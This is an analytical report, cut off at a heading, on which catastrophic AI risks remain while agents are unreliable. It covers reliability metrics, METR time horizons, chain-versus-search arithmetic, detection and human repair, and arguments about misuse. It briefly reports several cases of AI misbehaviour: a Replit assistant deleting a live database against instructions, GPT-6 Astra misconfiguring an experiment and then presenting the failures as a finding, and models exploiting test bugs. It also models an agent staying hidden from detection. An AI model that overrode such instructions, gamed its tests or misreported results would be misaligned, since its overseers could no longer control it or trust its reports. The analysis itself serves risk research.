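# Which catastrophic AI risks remain when AI agents are unreliable

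## What unreliable agents are, and how reliable agents are now

Catastrophic AI risks are ways AI systems could cause, or help people cause, harm on a national or global scale. Some seem to require an AI system that can carry out a long plan without help, while others seem to require only a malicious person with a capable tool. The question is which risks remain if AI systems are superhuman at some narrow tasks but nobody can trust them to work alone for long, and whether harm by people using AI then outweighs harm by AI systems pursuing their own aims.

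An AI model can find a flaw in software that experts had missed for years and still do badly on a long project that mostly needs good sense. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, saw this weakness when it gave leading models some of its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models. Astra set the limit on the length of their responses so low that 22% of the runs could return no answer, then treated those failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

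### Terms

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, to reach a goal. An agent is unreliable if it often succeeds but fails too frequently or too unpredictably for people to leave it unsupervised on long or high-stakes work. An unreliable agent can still outperform every human at one part of a job while needing supervision on the rest.

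Such a profile, superhuman at some tasks and below a competent person at others, is usually called jagged capability. The business scholar Ethan Mollick has called Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, "jagged AGI", as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system that matches people at most mental work.) AI's strengths are not always where one would expect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) that the pace of discovery had changed markedly for software vulnerabilities and mathematics. It found no clear acceleration in seven problems where people compete to make an algorithm more efficient, including the chess program Stockfish and the training of a small language model, although AI had contributed to some of the records.

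In this report, a catastrophe is harm on a national or global scale, such as mass death or the lasting loss of vital services or self-government. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with AI. Misalignment is an AI system acting on aims or habits that its developers and users did not want. An accident is harm that no person or AI system aimed at, caused by error or by how systems interact. Some real cases are hard to classify. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which an AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Whether that was an accident or a small case of misalignment depends on why the assistant overrode the instructions, which outsiders can rarely know.

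Reliability is also different from alignment. As Rabanser and colleagues note, an agent can behave consistently and judge its own chances of success well while pursuing something its user never wanted. Reliability would make such an agent more dangerous.

### How researchers measure reliability

Most tests of agents report accuracy, the share of tasks that the agent completes, usually from one attempt at each. Accuracy doesn't measure how predictable the failures are. If an agent fails on 10% of its tasks, users can do those tasks themselves when they are always the same recognisable ones, but have to check everything when the failures are random.

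Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University looked for a better measure of reliability in aviation, nuclear power and car-making, where engineers have had to define reliability for decades. They settled on four dimensions and twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What a reliable agent does | How the Princeton group measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task | Ran every task five times |
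| Robustness | Keeps working when conditions change in ways that should not matter | Reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats, and compared accuracy with the normal rate |
| Predictability | Knows when it is likely to be wrong | Had the agent rate its own confidence after each task |
| Safety | Keeps to the rules, and does little damage when it breaks them | Had a language model judge how often the agent broke set rules, and how badly |

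The score for consistent outcomes on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the fraction of runs in which the agent completes the task. An agent that succeeds in all five of its runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five runs also scores 1, because it is perfectly consistent. A model's consistency score therefore falls from 1 to 0 when it improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time.

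The overall reliability score excludes safety and averages the other three dimensions, because an average would hide the safety failures that matter most. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something disastrous the other 1% would still score well.

The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Tau-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent talks to customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. The group used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

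Accuracy rose substantially over those 24 months, but reliability rose only a little. It improved moderately on Tau-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they repeated it under the same conditions. They tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in different orders. They coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently, which is the opposite of what one would expect from conventional software.

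The results on self-knowledge were mixed. Recent models are noticeably better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence more closely matches how often they succeed. Calibration alone is of limited use, because an agent that states 80% confidence on every task and succeeds at 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which results to check. Models' ability to tell their successes from their failures improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. The newest models broke rules much less often, and their most common remaining violation was a wrong charge or refund.

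The study is good evidence that reliability lagged behind accuracy up to the middle of 2026, but weaker evidence about how large the gap is now, because the newest models it tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the latest. Its two benchmarks cover a narrow slice of what agents do, and each was run with only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. Another scaffold might have produced quite different results. Some of the flat trend may also come from the consistency formula. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency, and Rabanser and colleagues suspect this is because larger models know more ways to solve a problem and so vary more. But a weak model that fails the same tasks every time would also score as consistent.

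### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of what agents can do on their own comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It grew out of the observation that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for single steps. Consistent with this, METR found that the length of a task strongly predicted whether an agent completed it.

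A time horizon is the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt well over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task, throws out successes that came from cheating, and fits a curve in which the agent's chance of success falls as the human time grows. The 50% horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%.

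People misread the number in several ways:

- It does not measure how long an agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task and not the time on the clock.
- A 50% horizon of two hours does not mean a coin toss on each two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third of them, always failed at another third, and varied on the rest.
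- The human in the comparison is a newcomer, closer to a freelance contractor on the first day than to an employee who knows the project.
- It does not carry over to other work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, and its own tasks are cleaner than most jobs, with clear instructions and a computer to score the result.
- A thousand one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task. METR counts only work that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces.

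METR does not publish a 99% horizon, the figure that would be most useful before leaving an agent alone with anything dangerous. Measuring it would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at higher success rates to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which have been very similar. That expectation covers how fast the 99% horizon is growing, but not how short it is now.

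By early 2026, the measure was also running out of hard tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought that was much too low. METR has since warned that estimates above 16 hours on those tasks are unreliable.

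Cheating, a small-scale form of misalignment, can make it hard to measure reliability at all. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted the model's attempts to exploit bugs in the test or break the rules of the task. METR detected such attempts more often than in any public model it had run with the same basic setup.

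Outside statisticians have found that the trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Equal distances on METR's chart therefore do not always represent equal progress. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

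METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, and the exponential trend held. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows about tenfold in a year, whereas from 2019 through 2025 it doubled a little less than twice a year.

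Models did worse on open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. Those two verdicts are hard to reconcile unless the bar is lower than usefulness. Either way, models are improving at judgment too, though they started from a lower level. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish.

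The most likely reason for the split is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works best on tasks where success can be checked quickly and reliably. Code can be tested right away, but it takes months to learn whether a new research direction was a good choice. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* is consistent with this explanation. It found a speed-up on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI cautions that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

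### Agents on real work

If easy checking explains the agents' progress, they should do worse on ordinary work than on benchmarks, because ordinary work seldom comes with an answer key. Data from inside the AI companies suggest that they do. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged the results. The November instalment showed that the agents' performance was still uneven. They completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished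 model.

The gap is much wider when the required success rate is higher. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the companies' internal data with horizons he estimated from general benchmark scores. For the same models at 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. For the strongest models as of 1 September, he reconstructed a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours, and his ratios imply real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

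Those last figures are bleak, but they can be consistent with agents finishing nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks if success on real work starts well below 100% and falls slowly as tasks get longer. Critics of Naam have suggested one possible reason, which is that some of the tasks may be impossible. If 15% of the tasks in a company's data were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at about 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would fall sharply for reasons that have little to do with its skill. Critics also object that general benchmark scores may be a poor basis for estimating horizons, and that Anthropic, which has published less data of this kind, may be far ahead. The factor of 33 is a rough estimate, but the error would have to be very large to eliminate the gap.

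Epoch AI tested models on its own work and graded them by the standards it applies to its employees. In the October round, the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on the grading sheets. Hong and colleagues argue that this is a fail because a manager would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks such as picking up a house style from examples. When Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic and shown many examples of Epoch's style, it produced a cluttered chart.

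A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the successors of both leaders, and again none met the employee standard. Two of the six top Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so even the highest scores there do not guarantee work that Epoch would accept from its staff. Epoch is one small organisation judging by its own taste, and other workplaces would have different standards. The most telling result may be that Fable 5.1 got a basic charting task right on the first try most of the time, so Epoch dropped the task from the evaluation and now partly automates it.

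Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) built *GDPx*, a benchmark of professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, to be hard for the best models. The best model scores only 12% on it, but the tasks are deliberately hard, so that score is not an estimate of how often an agent would fail at a lawyer's everyday work.

### How far the premise holds in December 2026

Agents are now largely reliable on well-specified software tasks that have automatic tests and would take a skilled person hours, and they often finish ones that would take a day or more. The leading labs also have stronger models than those available to the public. METR (2026) had made its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 by 23 September, almost seven weeks before it published them. It judged the model substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It thought the model was unlikely to be able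 to fully automate AI research, but was unsure.

Agents are still unreliable at work that is open-ended, where feedback comes late, or where nobody can say exactly what success would look like. They are unreliable at almost all work by the standard that engineers apply to systems that can kill people. Rabanser and colleagues cite a target from American aviation regulators of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The published time horizons for agents, which measure the length of tasks they can complete, are for success rates of 50% and 80%.

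Agents are therefore unreliable to different degrees in different domains, and possibly only for a few more years. If the length of the tasks they can complete grows tenfold each year, it will rise from one working week to about ten by late 2027, at least on the kind of task that METR can score. Newsroom America notes that a heavily redacted METR study in November suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, so progress may accelerate. The consequences of unreliability apply only in fields where agents are still unreliable, and only while they remain so.

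How reliable an agent needs to be also depends on whether a person checks its work. Coding assistants spread widely while they still made many mistakes, because programmers read the code before it takes effect. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks can be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. A person who intends harm can check an agent's work as well as anyone else can, so an unreliable agent can be useful to them too.

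## Why some dangers need long error-free work and others do not

An agent that fails often is useless for jobs that a single failure ruins, but it can do well at jobs where a failure wastes only one attempt. If an agent is adding up a column of 100 numbers, a slip anywhere makes the total wrong. But an agent that has to find a prime number near 500 million can do it by guessing. About one number in 20 is prime in that range, so nearly all of its guesses will be wrong, but a computer can test each one in a fraction of a second, and wrong guesses do no harm.

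### Chains and searches

Adding the column is a chain, a series of steps that must all go right. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets a chain of *k* steps right with probability *p*ᵏ. An agent that is right 95% of the time at each step has a 0.6% chance of completing 100 steps without error (0.95¹⁰⁰).

Finding the prime is a search, so only one attempt has to succeed. If each guess has a 5% chance of being right, the chance that 100 guesses all miss is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, which is also the chance that the agent that is right 95% of the time succeeds at its job. The searching agent therefore has a 99.4% chance of finding a prime, even though it is wrong 95% of the time.

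In a search, extra attempts can make up for a lack of skill. An agent that succeeds on 5% of attempts needs 90 attempts for a 99% chance of at least one success, and an agent that succeeds on 1% needs 459. The weaker agent costs about five times as much to run, but the total may still be very small.

Retries can also make a long chain succeed if the final result is easy to check, because the agent can repeat the whole chain until a result passes. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a 100-step chain needs about 117 runs for an even chance of at least one success. This quickly becomes impractical as chains get longer, and a 200-step chain would need almost 20,000 runs.

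Long chains depend much more than short ones on the accuracy of each step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the chain formula to show that an agent with per-step accuracy *p* can complete ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps at a required success rate *s*. For a 50% success rate, that is about 14 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest feasible chain ten times as long. Any protection that comes from a chain's length can therefore disappear faster than ordinary test scores suggest.

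Time horizons measure ability at chains of dependent steps, because METR leaves out work that splits into independent pieces, such as searching 10 million words of text for a few specific details. An agent with a one-hour time horizon can therefore complete a search that would take one person years, as long as each attempt is short.

All this depends on how good the check is. Software testers often feed a program random inputs until it crashes, and a crash is hard to mistake for anything else. Other checks let some failures through, so they need to be more accurate when successes are rarer. Suppose a check passes every success but also 5% of failures. If one attempt in 20 succeeds, about half of the attempts that pass are real successes. If one in 1,000 succeeds, only about 2% are, and somebody has to use a slower method to pick them out.

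Most real projects mix the two structures. If a project has ten stages, and each is a search that succeeds 99.4% of the time, the whole project succeeds 94% of the time. Adding one stage that has no check, and that the agent gets right half the time, lowers this to 47%. Whether an unreliable agent can finish a project therefore depends largely on the stages without checks.

### Detection

The search formula treats failures as free, but sometimes a failure alerts someone who can put a stop to the attempts. Suppose a photographer wants a picture of a shy bird. Each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a good one, and each failed attempt has a 20% chance of scaring the bird away for good. Failures that the bird doesn't notice leave the photographer no worse off than before. The chance of success is therefore the chance of a good picture on any one attempt, divided by the chance that the attempt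 ends the matter either way. If *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and *d* is the chance that a failure is noticeable enough to end the effort, this gives

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

With *p* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.2, the photographer gets the picture 21% of the time. Patience and money can't raise that figure, because the attempts end in success or detection after about four tries on average. With *d* = 0.01 the chance rises to 84%, so the result depends heavily on how closely anyone is watching.

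The formula also assumes that there is only one bird. If there is another in the next tree, a photographer who scares off the first can move on and keep searching. Detection is therefore a strong defence only if it leads to something that stops the searcher from starting again elsewhere.

### Repair

People can also catch an agent's errors before they do damage. If a reviewer catches and fixes nine in ten of the errors in the 100-step chain, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the chance of completing the chain rises from 0.6% to about 61%. Catching and fixing 99 in 100 raises that chance to 95%. The reviewer has to check every step and be able to recognise a mistake, but often doesn't need to be able to do the step unaided.

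An automatic check at every step can do the same job. If an agent gets up to three independent attempts at each step, and the check detects every failure, the agent fails a step once in 8,000 times and completes the 100-step chain 98.8% of the time. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) took this approach much further. It divided the task into the smallest possible steps, corrected errors at each one, and discarded outputs whose structure suggested a mistake. Without any correction, an agent would have to make fewer than one error in 1.4 million steps to have a 50% chance of finishing. Few jobs can be divided this way, but for those that can, the agent's own horizon hardly matters.

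People can also do the steps that an agent can't, which is especially useful when the agent's capability is jagged. Suppose an agent is 99.9% reliable on each of 97 steps but can't do the other three. It never finishes on its own, but it finishes 91% of the time if a person can do those three steps.

### Correlated failures

The calculations so far assume that attempts are independent, but an agent's failures on a task tend to repeat. GPT-5's results varied on only about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, and the rest were split between tasks it always completed and tasks it always failed. If it has even odds on the tasks where its results vary, it succeeds half the time on a first attempt. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would then succeed 99.9% of the time. But GPT-5 could complete at most 67% of the tasks, because retrying doesn't help with those it always fails.

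This pattern is common. When one AI system attempted the same task repeatedly in METR's data, every run had the same result in 83% of cases, according to Fithian, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, gave the model GLM-5.3-Flash three attempts at each task. The model succeeded at least once on 54% of the tasks in the "go" category and all three times on 31%. It never succeeded on any of the 18 tasks in the "divert" category.

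Correlation between attempts makes retries less useful, but it also makes an agent more consistent at tasks it can do. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites early results on tau-bench, a simulated customer-service test, where GPT-4o succeeded at 61% of tasks on one attempt. If its attempts were independent, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on only 2% of tasks, but it did so on 25%.

This limits a search more when the searcher needs one particular thing. A tester who has to find a flaw in one given program may be stuck if the agent always fails on it, while one who would accept a flaw in any of 100 programs can skip those where the agent fails. Changing the model or the method can also help if the new one has different weaknesses.

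Review by AI is also weaker when the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so engineers can't multiply their separate failure rates to estimate how often all of them will fail. If a second copy of the model catches only half of the first one's errors, the 100-step chain succeeds about 8% of the time, compared with 61% when the reviewer catches nine in ten. Human reviewers also have blind spots, but these are less likely to match the model's.

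### Ord's half-life model

People who want to leave an agent unsupervised need to know its horizon at a success rate of 99% or higher, which METR does not publish. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple way to estimate it. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where a task's length is the time a human would need to do it. The agent's success rate would then halve each time the task grew by a fixed number of minutes. That number is the agent's half-life, and it equals its 50% horizon.

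Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The horizon at any success rate *s* is ln(*s*)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of it. Each further nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) divides the horizon by about ten.

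Ord explains the pattern by treating a long task as a chain of subtasks and suggesting that agents are not very good at recovering from a failed one. He offered this half-life model as a baseline, and left open whether it would apply outside METR's tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The half-life model predicts that its 80% horizon would be 19 minutes, and it was 15. The half-life model fits people much less well. They succeeded at about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, which under the model implies a 0.4% success rate on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20% of those. This may be because people are better at fixing their earlier mistakes, or because the data combined people of different ability.

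Later in 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% reliability and about 25 minutes for 80%, as the forum user tdko reported in *tdko's shortform*. The half-life model predicts 44 minutes at 80%. METR's estimate is well below that, but a reply to the post gives a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 65 minutes, so GPT-5 alone can't refute the half-life model. The wider pattern is a bigger problem for it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a revised version of METR's first time-horizon paper, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while Ord's model predicts about three times.

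In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant failure rate. A reanalysis of METR's data had used the Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter to the half-life model. A shape of 1 gives a constant failure rate, and a lower value gives a rate that falls as the task goes on. The shape was below 1 for every AI system, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. If so, agents would do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

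The table applies both versions to GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

| Required success rate | Horizon with a constant failure rate | Horizon with a Weibull shape of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 44 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 7 seconds |

The Weibull figure for 80% is closer to METR's 25 minutes. Nobody knows which figure for 99% is closer to the truth, and Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but its 99% horizons are about 20 times as long as the Weibull curve's.

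In both versions, the 99% horizon is still far below the 50% horizon. If an agent's 50% horizon were a 40-hour working week, its 99% horizon would be about 35 minutes with a constant failure rate and about two minutes with a shape parameter of 0.6. But if horizons double every 3.6 months, the recent pace that Faisal described, and the curve keeps its shape, the 99% horizon would take roughly two to three years to reach a full working week.

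### Whether agents become steadier or shakier during a task

The curves can't establish that an agent's failure rate falls during a task. If it did fall, long jobs would be more feasible, because an agent that had survived the first hour would be more likely to survive the second. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within every task but higher on hard tasks than on easy ones. The hard tasks lower its success rate even at short lengths, while the easy ones keep it up at long lengths. The combined curve then looks like that of an agent whose failure rate falls as it works. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first essay. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved more generally that no curve of the METR or Weibull type, however well measured, can rule out a failure rate that rises during a task.

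Zhao then tested whether an agent does equally well on the same steps in a short task and a long one. The task was a chain of small calculations, each using the result of the one before. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 such chains eight times each. It got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs. When those 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain, it got them all right in 573 runs. A second open model, gpt-oss-20b, did even worse on the longer version of its own test. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. These were small models on an artificial task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to leading agents. The results still give reason to doubt that *p* stays fixed as *k* grows, and the plain chain formula may overstate the chance of completing a long chain without error.

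Sinha and colleagues found a related problem when models kept a running sum, looking up one number per turn and adding it to the total. Even Qwen3-32B, the best of the models they tested without step-by-step reasoning, fell below 50% success within 15 turns, although its first step was nearly perfect. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors later. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reason before answering were not affected by their earlier mistakes. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps.

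Zhao's results also suggest that restarting partway through a long task can reduce errors. When Qwen3-8B started the second half of the chain as a new task, from the correct intermediate value, its error rate fell back to the level of a short task. Someone has to supply that correct value, so an agent working alone benefits only if it can check its own progress.

### Five questions about any danger

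How far an agent's unreliability limits a danger depends on the answers to five questions.

1. How long is the chain? Only steps that must all go right, with no check in between, count towards its length. At 95% per step, ten such steps succeed 60% of the time and 100 almost never do. The answer goes out of date as agents improve.

2. Is there a cheap check? If there is, an agent with a very low hit rate may be good enough. The check also has to be available before the final act. An engineer can test a bridge's steel in a laboratory, but some faults appear only once there is traffic on the bridge.

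3. What does a failure cost? An agent with a 5% hit rate fails 19 times for each success on average. That is fine if a failure costs a little computing time, and prohibitive if it uses up a year's work or a scarce material. It also matters who pays, since a cost that falls on strangers may not deter a reckless or malicious person. In some cases the failure is itself the harm, and then unreliability adds to the danger. An error that happens once in 10,000 runs has a 63% chance of happening at least once in 10,000 runs.

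4. Must it stay hidden? If failures are noticeable and someone can act on them, the number of attempts is limited whatever the budget. Staying hidden for a long time is also a chain. With a 1% chance of exposure at each step, an agent gets through 100 steps unnoticed only 37% of the time.

5. Can a person fill the gaps? A person can check results, repair errors, restart a stalled job from a sound point and do the steps that the agent can't. Someone who misuses AI is there to do all of this from the start. A misaligned AI system would have to manage without such help, or else find people to help it, knowingly or not.

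## Two views that put people first: misuse as the main danger, and misuse as containable

A person using an unreliable agent can supply the long-term planning and persistence it lacks, so a technology can lead to catastrophe without acting on its own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument about technology in general in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Some people see misuse as the main danger from AI. Others agree that people pose a greater danger than rogue machines, but expect fairly ordinary defences to contain misuse.

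### Why misuse might be the main danger

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put a ball back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom considers this lucky, since nobody knew it before doing the physics.

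Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing illegal things, nothing reliably makes states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. Some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a city-destroying weapon whatever the punishment. That would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

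Whether a technology is a black ball depends on how easy it is to use and how much damage one use does. If five people with moderate skills needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities might survive. Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years if the same group could instead make a disease that kills billions in that time. Only one group would have to succeed, so the catastrophe could happen even if most attempts failed.

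Reducing the number of people with such motives would help surprisingly little. Nobody knows how many attackers a new technology would need to devastate civilisation, and Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. If the number could be anywhere from 1 to 100,000, the range covers five orders of magnitude. Halving the number of willing attackers is a change of 0.3 orders of magnitude, so it would lower the risk by only about 6 percentage points.

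Other defences have gaps too. Secrecy fails when someone else makes the same discovery, and deterrence fails against people who don't mind being caught. Controls on materials work only if the materials are rare. Bostrom concludes that a general defence would need extremely effective policing, and describes a world where everyone wears cameras and microphones that AI monitors constantly. He acknowledges serious downsides but mostly leaves them aside. He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

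In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, explains how AI could increase the number of capable attackers. Large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and he suspects that people who have one tend to lack the other. Someone able to make a biological weapon probably has a doctorate, self-discipline and a promising career to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually has none of these, but AI could supply the expertise. Amodei argues that ability can be rare among people with the motive even though many known terrorists were fairly well educated, because if attacks are very difficult, only able people will succeed.

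He compares the help he fears to technical support. A person does the work over weeks or months and asks an AI model for advice whenever something goes wrong. The model doesn't have to work alone, but its advice has to be correct on the points that matter, and a novice may not be able to tell good advice from bad. Unreliability therefore reduces this danger most when mistakes are hard to notice.

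Amodei takes most seriously the objection that people who could use such help may not want it. Biological weapons might infect the attacker, can't easily be aimed at particular victims, and take more patience than most disturbed people have. He thinks attacks probably won't start as soon as they become widely possible. But he considers this flimsy protection, because some terrorists are patient and even a very rare motive "only has to materialize once".

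Misuse also includes actions by governments and armies. Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, covers existential catastrophes that result mainly from human decisions. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, which is more severe than what this report requires for a catastrophe. Martin considers both capable AI agents and powerful AI tools, which match or exceed people at specific tasks but aren't generally capable agents. Unreliable agents would be close to these tools. He sorts the main scenarios into three groups.

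| Scenario | Plausibility | Severity | Martin's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | Moderate | High | Wars have clear routes to mass destruction, and many precedents |
| Totalitarian rule | Low | Moderate to high | Totalitarian states are rare, but a stable global one could be permanent |
| Decay of society | High | Low to moderate | Most of the harms are diffuse, with no clear route to existential catastrophe |

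Martin ranks war first, but he thinks one form of decay, in which small groups gain access to weapons of mass destruction, may be comparable. His scores reflect intuition rather than rigorous analysis. Among technologies, he is most worried in the near term about biological weapons and cyberattacks, because they depend heavily on software. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks*, a summary of the report, contrasts these two with autonomous drones, which hardware constraints make harder to develop.

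Neither Martin nor Amodei ranks misuse above misalignment overall. Martin sets AI takeover aside to compare misuse risks with each other. He says that misuse becomes prominent if AI advances gradually enough, over years, for human organisations to remain the main actors. He also assumes that AI systems are aligned enough, or have little enough autonomy, that misalignment does not overshadow misuse. In an appendix, he writes that misaligned AI plausibly accounts for most existential risk from all sources.

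Amodei lists five dangers: misalignment (AI systems with dangerous aims of their own), destruction by small groups, the seizure of power by large actors, economic disruption, and indirect effects of rapid change. He worries about the seizure of power "likely substantially more" than about destruction by small groups, but he doesn't say where misalignment ranks. He denies that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, but calls it a real risk. He assumes AI systems that can work alone for days or weeks and run as millions of copies.

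The claim that misuse dominates when agents are unreliable is therefore an inference from their arguments. The inference is reasonable because agents that can't work alone would satisfy Martin's second assumption even if nobody had solved alignment.

### Why misuse might be containable

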